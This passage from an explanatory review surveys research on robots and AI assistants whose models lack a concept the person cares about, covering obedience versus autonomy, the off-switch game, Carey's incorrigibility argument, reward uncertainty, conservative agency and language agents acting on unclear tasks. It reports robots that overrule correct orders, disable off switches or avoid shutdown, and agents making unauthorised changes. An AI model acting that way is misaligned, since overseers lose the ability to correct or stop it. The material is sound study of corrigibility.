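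The robot then names the neglected feature, saying for instance that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it interprets the old demonstrations, it gives that feature a low β. For the new ones, it gives the feature a high β and all the others a low one, because the person was presumably concentrating on what the robot had just mentioned.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot asked for three more demonstrations after either giving no guidance, performing the movement it currently rated best, or naming the neglected feature. The table gives the average change in the quality of the robot's chosen movements, where 1 would be a change from the worst available movement to the best.

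| What the robot did before asking | Change |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Performed its current best movement | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse unless it named the feature when asking, and even then the improvement was only about 2% of the range. Much of that improvement came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers gave every feature the same β, even the demonstrations it requested by naming the feature made it worse (−0.017). When they applied the special weighting to all three kinds of request, the results no longer differed significantly.

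When the robot named the feature, people let the other features vary more, and most said they had emphasised the named one. When they watched the robot move instead, they often misjudged which feature was the problem. Even so, five people preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance, and people found the three kinds of request about equally demanding. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't account for mistakes it might make in identifying the feature.

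### Choosing between two movements

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues spare the person another demonstration by asking them to compare two movements.

The standard version of this method starts from everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations, including accidental inferences about neglected features, and wastes its first few questions undoing them. The new version discards those inferences, keeps what the robot learned about well-demonstrated features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are usually about them.

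The method's largest improvement over the standard version was 30.8%, after four questions in a simulated kitchen. The earlier demonstrations in that kitchen had neglected both the robot's distance from a person and whether it pointed a utensil at them. Across 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features, the average improvement was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

In the user study, 12 people watched simulated movements and answered ten questions about each of two neglected features. They did this with and without the improved starting point, and with and without an explanation that named the feature. The improved starting point and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each). With an explanation, people found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and better understood the purpose of the questions (p = 0.026), but they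 did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. As in the earlier study, the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected.

One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The simulations suggest this is a real difficulty. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explained questions improved the robot's choices at first and then made them worse. The answers concerned only that feature, so they didn't show how to balance it against the rest.

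Choosing is less physically tiring than demonstrating. People who answered explained questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for the participants in the earlier study who moved the arm. However, their overall workload was not significantly lower, and the comparison is between different groups of people.

### When the feature is not on the list

Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they address a lack of evidence about something the robot can measure. They could make matters worse if the concept itself is missing.

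Suppose the list does not include distance to the laptop. The person always steers around the laptop, which is in a different place each day, so some of their detours are long and others short. Because path length varies so much between demonstrations, the robot may conclude that the person neglected it and ask them to concentrate on it, although they were carefully avoiding the laptop. Asking them to choose between a long and a short movement would be no better, since their answer would depend on which one passed over the laptop.

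The robot would do better to use the same demonstrations to look for a new feature. ALGAE does this by querying a language model about what distinguishes the person's path from the robot's own. Merker and colleagues allow for features that a robot has learned or a language model has supplied, so once distance to the laptop is one of the robot's features, their questions could help it work out how much that distance matters.

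## The case for deferring to the person

A person can give a robot a concept it lacks by teaching it a feature, describing the feature or demonstrating it. A robot that defers may be able to do what the person wants without acquiring the concept. Someone who orders it to take the detour has already taken account of the laptop and anything else they care about, so a robot that obeys benefits from their whole judgement, including the part it cannot represent.

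"Deferring" can mean several things, however. The robot might carry out the literal order and take the detour, which requires it to understand the order. It might hand back control and let the person move the cup. The robot doesn't need to understand the order for that, but the person must be able and willing to do the work. Or, if it knows whom to ask, it might refer the matter to someone who has the concept, for instance by asking the laptop's owner how close is too close.

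### What obedience costs

Milli and colleagues studied literal obedience. In their model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. A robot's obedience is the probability that it does what the person ordered. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns, on average, than it would by obeying:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

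A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

Disobedience can be worthwhile because people make mistakes. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the weights (the average of the candidates, each counted according to its probability) does at least as well as an obedient one at every step. This is because following the order is always one of the robot's options, so it does something else only when it expects a better result.

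Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. As it learns the true weights, it ends up following only the orders that are best. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot gains in the end, though it learns more slowly because their orders are noisier.

All of this assumes that the true reward function is among the robot's hypotheses. Suppose the person minds about the laptop as before, so the straight route is worth 0.42 to them and the detour 1.02. The table compares an obedient robot with two that ignore orders. One knows all three weights and always takes the detour. The other lacks the laptop feature, has settled on weights of 0.8 and 0.6 for the other two, and always goes straight. (As before, a high β means a reliable person, the reverse of Milli and colleagues' own convention.)

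| Person's β | Share of orders for the detour | Average reward for obeying | Δ with the laptop feature | Δ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.72 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.81 | +0.21 | −0.39 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1.02 | under +0.01 | −0.60 |

Disobedience helps most when the person is unreliable, provided the robot has the right features. If the robot lacks the laptop feature, disobedience does the most harm when the person is reliable, because the robot then overrules nearly every order even though nearly every order was right.

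### Too few features or too many

Milli and colleagues' simulations show the same effect in robots that learn as they go. The person chose among ten actions with ten randomly generated features, and had a β of 2 (0.5 in the table's convention). The researchers varied how many features the robot's model included. Robots with too few features obeyed less often than with the right model, and their advantage could be negative, which means blind obedience would have served the person better. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than with the right model, but still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

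Extra features make more orders look reasonable to the robot. As it receives more orders, it learns that the irrelevant features have weights near zero, so including them only slows its learning. But the robot can't learn the weight of a feature it doesn't have, however many orders it receives. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

That advice is sound if the robot has all the relevant features as well as the extra ones. The simulations did not include a robot that had extra features but lacked some relevant ones, and a designer who used a long list written by a language model would probably end up with such a robot. It could explain most orders with the wrong features and become confident enough to disobey.

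How the robot estimates the weights also matters. The researchers favour the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the person's orders most probable, ignoring any earlier assumptions about which weights are plausible. After a single order, these weights make the ordered action the best one, if any weights can. A robot that uses this estimate will therefore follow the first order whenever any other robot that acts on estimated weights would. A robot that starts with strong assumptions may refuse a first order even when some weights would make the ordered action the best.

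The maximum likelihood robot also makes the same choices whatever value of β it assumes, because a wrong β only scales all the weights by the same factor. For a robot with prior opinions, β determines how much an order should count against those opinions, so a wrong β can lead to wrong choices.

### Ten orders before any disobedience

Milli and colleagues use this initial obedience to test for missing features. The robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it also estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree with the order. If it agrees less often than a threshold close to 100%, it stays obedient permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on what it has learned from all the orders together.

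A robot with a single feature, for example, can find weights to justify only two of ten actions, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least. If the person's orders have nothing to do with the feature, the robot can justify only about two in ten of them, so it remains obedient. In simulation, robots with missing features earned more with this test than without it, and robots with all the features did equally well either way.

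The test is much less sensitive to small gaps. It depends on orders that no weights can explain, like the one for the medium cup, and a robot with nine of the ten relevant features will rarely receive one. Such a robot would score ten out of ten and then begin to disobey. This is a significant weakness, because a robot is more likely to be missing just one feature.

### Why an uncertain robot would wait

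A robot can also defer because it has worked out that deferring is best. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this happens. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

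If the person always decides correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is

min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

The first quantity is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the straight route is worth 1 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −3. The two quantities are then 0.8 and 0.6, so waiting is better than acting, the next best choice, by 0.6.

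The table gives the expected reward of acting and waiting for this robot and for one that is certain the route is worth 1.

| Robot's belief about its plan | Acting at once | Waiting, person always right | Waiting, person's β = 1 | Waiting, person chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 1, 20% chance of −3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Certain of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

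The second robot has no hypothesis under which the plan is bad, which can easily happen when its model lacks the feature that makes the plan bad. It therefore expects to gain nothing by waiting for a person who never makes mistakes, and to do worse by waiting for one who does.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The car can already determine what it should do, and it would learn very little from the toddler's choice. But a robot that lacks a concept may also conclude that it would learn very little from an adult who keeps pressing the switch for a reason the robot cannot represent.

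Any serious possibility that the plan is bad gives the robot a reason to wait, even if it lacks the right hypothesis. A robot without the laptop feature might wait because it is unsure how much the person minds a tilted cup. But this protection depends on luck, and it fades as the robot learns about tilt. A comment under the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* on the forum LessWrong describes where this could lead. An AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may not believe them when they beg for chocolate, and may attribute the request to a bias against admitting their true taste.

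Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

Their result also depends on the person being the only source of information. If the robot could learn what it needs elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. A robot might also avoid shutdown because it knows things the person doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues in which this could happen even with robots that have the right goals.

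### When the true goal is not among the hypotheses

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot with a faulty model may have no reason to follow even an order to shut down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. The robot doesn't know which kind of person it is serving. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it infers about them. In 5% of all cases, the robot has the error and serves someone who loses 50, which lowers the average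 result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders people give.

Adding a shutdown command changes nothing if the robot is free to ignore it. If the programmers force the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which raises the average to 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows about the forced shutdown may avoid situations in which the person can use it. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working robot switch itself off, and one that exactly replaces the reward it would lose leaves its behaviour dependent on trivial advantages and disadvantages.

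A sign error differs from a missing feature, but Carey argues that many other mistakes in a robot's model would cause similar trouble. To be safe from all of them, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but a robot without the laptop feature cannot be uncertain about how much the laptop matters.

This undermines the idea that uncertainty automatically produces deference, but designers can still build deference in directly. Carey recommends a small, separately checked module that can override the rest of the system, provided the system has no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate rewards that guarantee it will accept correction in a version of the off-switch game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal that rewarding deference and penalising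 attempts to avoid shutdown during training could make accepting correction a stable habit. It is an open question whether the habit would last in unfamiliar situations, including many in which the AI lacks the intended concept.

Carey also describes a robot that would pass Milli and colleagues' ten-order test and still fail the person. Suppose the robot treats two similar cups as one object, and the person always wants the one their daughter made. The robot records ten orders for "the cup", agrees with all of them, and then fetches the wrong cup every time. The test compares the robot's choices with the orders as the robot classifies them, so it can't detect a distinction the robot doesn't make. In Carey's version, the robot confuses two actions, and the better one could even be shutting down.

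### An order phrased in the missing concept

The hardest objection to literal obedience is that an AI that lacks the concept a person intends has no literal order to carry out. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to plan a memorial lunch and adds, "Keep it dignified." If the assistant has no idea what they would count as dignified, it can only guess. That means acting on its own estimate of what they want, which is what deferring is supposed to avoid.

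Milli and colleagues' model leaves this problem out because every order in it is one of the actions on the robot's own list, so the robot always understands the order, even though it may not understand the person's reasons. That is realistic for a push on the arm or for commands such as "stop" and "go left", but much less so for requests that describe a result and leave the means to the assistant. The case for literal obedience is therefore strong when the missing concept is needed only to understand the person's reasons, but it fails when the concept is needed to understand the order itself.

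An AI that hands control back to the person doesn't have to interpret an intention it has no concept for. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) presents a robot that does this. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while it infers what they are trying to do and helps. If the robot hasn't learned the task, its help pulls them towards the wrong goal. The robot in the paper checks whether any intention in its repertoire explains the steering, and if none does, it gives the person full control. It then learns the new intention from their unassisted demonstration and adds it to its repertoire.

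In a case study and a user study, this robot performed well when it already knew the person's intention, and outperformed earlier shared autonomy methods when it didn't. Handing back control can thus provide a demonstration as well as avoid harm. But someone who needs the robot's help to steer may find the task hard without it, and a person who asked for help with a memorial lunch presumably did not want to plan it alone.

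### Borrowing someone else's word

The assistant could instead keep "dignified" as the person's word and rely on someone who knows how to apply it. People often do this. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of each was the same, a common deciduous tree. His word "elm" still referred to elms because his language community includes people who can tell the two apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, people wear and sell gold rings without being able to test the metal, and they consult an expert when they are in doubt.

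The philosopher Tyler Burge went further and argued in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) that other people's use of a word helps determine what a speaker thinks. He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only the joints. The patient is surprised, but gives up his belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

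Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history and sensations, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. There, the patient would have used "arthritis" correctly, and the same words would have expressed a different belief. In the original case, he had a belief about arthritis even though he partly misunderstood it.

An assistant with a poor grasp of dignity can still be useful on the same basis. It can pass the request to a caterer, who will be asked for a dignified lunch, not for whatever the assistant thinks that means. It can ask the family whether a slideshow of holiday photographs would be dignified. If they object to something it has planned, it can accept the correction, as Burge's patient did, instead of treating it as a slip.

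None of this lets the assistant choose the menu. Putnam could have ordered an elm from a nursery, but he couldn't have checked that the nursery had sent the right tree. The assistant also needs some minimal grasp of the word. A person who knows only that tigers are physical objects can say "give me a tiger", but Putnam thought there was little point in discussing tigers with someone who points to a snowball and asks if it is one. The assistant must at least know that "dignified" describes the manner of an occasion, or its questions will be useless.

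The other limit is that somebody has to have the concept. Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, discusses a woman who doesn't know what arthritis is but repeats her doctor's diagnosis to her husband. He argues that she has a "deferential concept" of arthritis, roughly "what the doctor calls arthritis", which refers to the same disease as the doctor's own concept. Another philosopher, Keith Donnellan, thought she believes only that she has something called arthritis. On either view, she can pass on the diagnosis but couldn't make it. A deferential concept works only if someone uses the word without relying on anybody else. If the assistant asks a caterer's booking system what would be dignified, and that system relies on the assistant's description, nobody has judged what would be dignified.

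Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference without Deference*, reject the idea that people must defer to experts to share a word's meaning. They note that neither Putnam nor Burge mentions deference in their famous papers, and that someone who trusts religious gurus over doctors can still mean arthritis by "arthritis". In their view, people rely on experts to learn about arthritis, not to fix what the word means. For an AI, this implies that using a word fluently doesn't guarantee knowing how to apply it. A language model may use "dignified" with its ordinary meaning in many sensible sentences and still be unable to tell whether this family would want the slideshow.

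Burge's patient was right to defer to his doctor because he was using a public word with a settled definition. The person who gave the order is the authority on a family's private name for a dish, and an assistant that consulted a dictionary would be correcting someone who had made no mistake. "Dignified" falls between these cases, because the caterer may know what is customary at memorial lunches, but only the family can say whether the dead woman would have hated it.

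## The case for continuing conservatively

Teaching, demonstrating and giving orders all take someone's time, and sometimes nobody has any to spare. If a person pushes the robot's arm aside on the way out the door, the robot is left with an unexplained push, a half-finished task, and nobody to teach it or take the cup. It can still continue carefully by not drawing conclusions from the push and by avoiding actions that would be disastrous if it has overlooked something important.

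### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

An ordinary learner treats every push as a comment on the features it knows. Bobu and colleagues add one factor, w, to the usual rule for updating the weights:

new θ = old θ + α · w · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Here α is the size of the step, as before, and w is the probability that the robot can explain the push. To calculate w, the robot compares two explanations:

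w = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ measures the support for the explanation that the push was about a known feature, and Γ₀ the support for the explanation that it was about something else. To calculate each, the robot takes a probability derived from β̂, its measure of how efficiently the person pushed, and multiplies it by how well the explanation predicts the change in the features. For Γ₁, the robot uses exp(θ · change) as the second factor, because a push about a known feature should improve the reward. For Γ₀, it treats the change as random noise, which for a single feature gives √(ν/π) · exp(−ν · change²). A larger ν means that the robot expects smaller accidental changes.

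Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, with a weight of 0. A push lowers the height total by 0.5, and α is 0.4. An ordinary learner moves the weight to −0.20, concluding that the person likes the cup low. With ν = 1, the noise term is 0.44, and the cautious rule gives these results:

| What the person did | Chance, judging by β̂, that the robot can explain it | w | New weight |
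|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed straight down | 90% | 0.96 | −0.19 |
| Twisted the arm to level the cup | 10% | 0.21 | −0.04 |

(The θ in Γ₁ is the new weight, which therefore appears on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve it numerically.)

Under the rule, the robot still learns the wrong lesson, only more slowly. Five twists in a row would move the weight to −0.21, slightly further than one well-aimed push would. The rule also needs careful tuning, because if ν is very small or very large, the noise term vanishes and the robot learns from everything again. Bobu and colleagues tuned it with the labelled pushes from their earlier test.

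### Twelve people and a badly held cup

The researchers then asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm in four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person watched the path they were supposed to teach, then worked with both the ordinary learner and the cautious one.

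The researchers mainly measured regret, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the ideal path. They also measured how far the robot's weights wandered as it learned.

| Measure | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the cautious rule (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Wandering of the weights | Less with the cautious rule (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

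In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding how they wanted the task done (p = 0.46) or at completing it (p = 0.348).

These ratings make sense. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle will hold the cup just as badly tomorrow, no matter how often someone straightens it today. The cautious rule only stops the robot from changing the height in response. This still helps, because otherwise the person would have to correct both the original mistake and the robot's misunderstanding of the correction.

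The rule might work less well for clumsy people, since an inefficient push about a known feature also gets a low w. The study found no sign of this, but the participants practised before each test and most had a technical background, so they probably pushed better than many people would at home.

### Treating instructions as evidence

A robot that ignores a push keeps its old plan, which may itself be dangerous. So a robot that is cautious about learning from a push also has to be cautious about how it acts.

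*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the mistakes designers make when they write reward functions. For example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it. A robot that follows the function literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

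The proposed solution is to treat the written function as evidence about what the engineer wants. The robot assumes she chose a function that works well in the places where she tested it:

P(written function | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true reward of the behaviour it produces in testing)

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward. There was no lava in testing, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start.

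Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose the coffee robot can sense electronics, but its designer only ever tested it on bare tables. It considers weights of −1, 0 and 1 for passing over electronics, all equally likely. Using the original rewards of 1.32 for the straight route and 1.02 for the detour, the scores are:

| Route | Weight −1 | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Average | Worst case |
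|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.32 | 1.32 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Around it | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

A robot that maximises its average reward goes over the laptop, just as it would without any uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot maximise its worst-case reward instead, so it goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little.

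Worst cases are comparable only if the rewards have a common reference point. Adding a constant to a feature never changes which route is best for a given set of weights, but it can change which route has the better worst case. The researchers tried several reference points. If the robot measures rewards relative to its starting position, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Measuring them relative to the average features in testing worked best, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones.

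In simulation, the robot was trained on maps of dirt and grass, then tested on maps that were 5% lava. It drove into lava less often than a robot that took the written function literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Lava produced unfamiliar measurements, and functions that penalised them were as plausible as the one the engineer had written.

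Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect that robots will need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

### Careful about the wrong things

The lava robot could be cautious because something in its input changed when it encountered lava. A robot that lacks a concept may have no such signal. The original coffee robot has features only for uprightness and shortness, so it prefers the straight route under any positive weights. That route therefore also has the better worst case, and the robot will carry the coffee over the laptop however pessimistic it is about its weights.

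It could be careful in other ways, such as staying farther from other cups or moving more slowly. Neither has anything to do with the laptop, and moving slowly would keep the coffee above it for longer.

The lava experiments show a mild version of this problem. In one condition, a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target before the robot evaluated it. The classifier had no label for lava, so it probably labelled some lava squares "target". The cautious robot did worse in this condition than when it used raw measurements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of inferring the reward function and its uncertainty from classified terrain, but the labels also discarded much of the information that made lava look unfamiliar. The researchers accept that their method can't be expected to work well unless the robot's candidate reward functions include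 one close to the true reward.

### Keeping options open

A robot may not need to know what it is protecting. Someone house-sitting for a stranger can avoid breaking things without knowing which of them the owner loves. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turn this into a method called attainable utility preservation. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. A robot that stays able to pursue many goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one once somebody explains it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that correcting a reward function is futile if the robot has already made the correct goal unattainable.

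The designer gives the robot a set of extra goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ is the most reward the robot could still collect if it pursued that goal from now on. An action's penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(after the action) − Qᵢ(after doing nothing)|

The robot divides this by the sum of the values after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a number λ, and subtracts the product from the reward for its task.

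Suppose there are three extra goals, worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 if the robot does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the robot can't get it out again, would change them to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. That is a total change of 0.8, or 40% of the original 2.0. Multiplied by λ = 0.67, the researchers' default, this lowers the robot's reward by 0.27. Walking around the crate would barely change the values, so it would barely lower the reward.

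The penalty counts gains as well as losses. This matters when the robot is about to be switched off, because disabling the switch would increase its ability to pursue nearly every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with randomly generated extra goals. The agent got a reward for its task, and they separately checked whether it caused a side effect that the reward function didn't include.

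| Side effect | Ordinary agent | Penalty, looking one step ahead | Penalty, looking several steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | Causes it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Bumping into a person | Causes it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Disabling its own off switch | Causes it | Causes it | Avoids it |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to be destroyed | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
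| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |

As few as five random goals were enough. If different goals had little to do with each other, it would have taken an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

The off switch shows why the robot has to look ahead. An extra goal of staying switched on might be worth 250 in the long run. The shutdown comes two steps later, so if the robot does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1 for disabling it now, when the real difference is 250. The successful agent avoided this mistake by simulating several steps, but it had a perfect model of its world. An agent with an imperfect model might not foresee such delayed effects.

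Too much caution also made the agent useless. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so would have ended the episode and any chance to pursue the extra goals.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) go further in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* and prove a guarantee about disasters that nobody has described. Their agent has a large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case across those models.

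If an agent has four models with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, it considers the first two when it is 80% pessimistic, the first three when it is 95% pessimistic, and all four when it is 98% pessimistic. At 98%, it therefore avoids a disaster that only the least likely model predicts.

A mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, can act for the agent. To estimate how well the mentor would do, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It hands the decision to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if all its plans have a worst case of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

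The proof of safety applies to any event that has never happened, such as coffee ruining a laptop. The agent's models include one that is identical to the true world except that the reward is zero forever once the event happens. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this model, because the event hasn't happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering the model, so it either avoids the event or asks the mentor, even if nobody has told it what the event is or why it would be bad.

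If b is the level of pessimism and q is the probability the agent gave the copy at the start, the chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time by itself is at least

1 − (1 − b) / q

With q at one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to be 99.99999% pessimistic. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first would help, because the true model and its copy would both become more probable. The guarantee covers only the first time something happens, so if coffee has already ruined one laptop, the guarantee doesn't cover a second.

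Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that the agent would need an impractical amount of computation unless its models were very simple. Later work gets closer to a usable method by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. They also explain why the agent needs help or an assumption of this kind. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting ruin, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, the agent can't know which to choose, however cautious it is.

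Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor. It can carry out a task it has already learned or abstain, and abstaining is always safe. It acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting in any group of situations where the results have been clearly bad. The radius of the region it treats as familiar is only twice as large for a million decisions as for a thousand. This avoids unlimited losses, but if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn and can only keep abstaining.

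### What general caution still has to detect

These results support part of the reply. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent spared a crate and a person without being given a rule about either, and Cohen and Hutter's proof covers events that nobody has named. But in both cases, the agent's input has to register what the agent is protecting.

The random goals in the grid worlds were defined over complete descriptions of the grid, including the crate's position. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs world-models that can detect the event from its own observations and actions. Liaw and Plaut measure the distance between inputs and assume that nearby inputs lead to similar results. If a robot's input consists of its joint angles and the cup's position, that input is the same whether or not there is a laptop on the table. Extra goals defined over that input all keep their value when coffee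 ruins the laptop, and the measured distance between the safe case and the disastrous one is zero.

This is still a weaker requirement than having the right feature. A camera image contains the laptop even if the robot doesn't know that laptops matter, so general caution could protect something that the reward function leaves out. But rich input makes learning slow. Liaw and Plaut's bound on total losses grows roughly as the number of decisions to the power (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of measurements in each input. With two measurements the power is 0.75, but with 50, as in the lava experiment, it is 0.98, so the bound on the average loss per decision barely falls over time.

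General caution also protects options, which aren't always what the person cares about. If someone wants the cup their daughter made, a conservative robot may bring a different one every day, because that mistake is easily undone. This is annoying but harmless, and the robot is arguably right to save its caution for mistakes that last. The slideshow at the memorial lunch is a worse case. Showing it can't be undone, but may leave the assistant just as able to do anything else it might be asked, so a penalty on lost options would not account for the harm.

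### When there is no safe default

Researchers are now extending the same ideas from grid worlds to language models that act through software. These models can finish a task and still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It reports that 15.2% of runs included a change or message that the user hadn't authorised. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was still 12.8%.

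In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt Turner and colleagues' penalty. They replace the extra goals with scores from several weaker models, and they raise or lower λ depending on whether recent actions caused harm. In a text adventure game, the method cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. They warn that the method controls how often harm happens over the long run, so it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

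Their method also needs a safe default action to compare other actions with, as Turner and colleagues' penalty does in practice. Doing nothing is often safe, but a robot that freezes while holding a tilted cup of coffee above a laptop may spill it. The adventure game had no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used as the default whichever action had the fewest violations on a list of known kinds. If a system lacks the concept the person cares about, such a list may leave out the harm it needs to avoid.

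## What language models do when a request is unclear

A language model can ask about a missing concept in plain words, which is much easier than guiding a robot arm or collecting demonstrations, but it may not ask. An assistant that doesn't know what a family means by "dignified" can still plan the whole memorial lunch, and the family may not discover the problem until the slideshow starts.

Researchers have studied how language models handle unclear requests in many settings, but usually with an easier problem than a missing concept. In most tests, the request either lacks a detail, such as a year or a file name, or has several readings that the model can represent.

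### A task replaced with "xxxx"

The closest test of a missing concept removes the entire task description. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected snapshots from the middle of recorded tasks in a simulated household, a set of school science experiments and an online shop. They replaced each task description with "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged, including the agent's earlier actions, what it could currently see and what it could do next. The prompt told the model that it could either act or ask the user a question. Five models each responded ten times to 400 snapshots. The table gives the share of responses in which the models acted.

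| Model | Household | Science experiments | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
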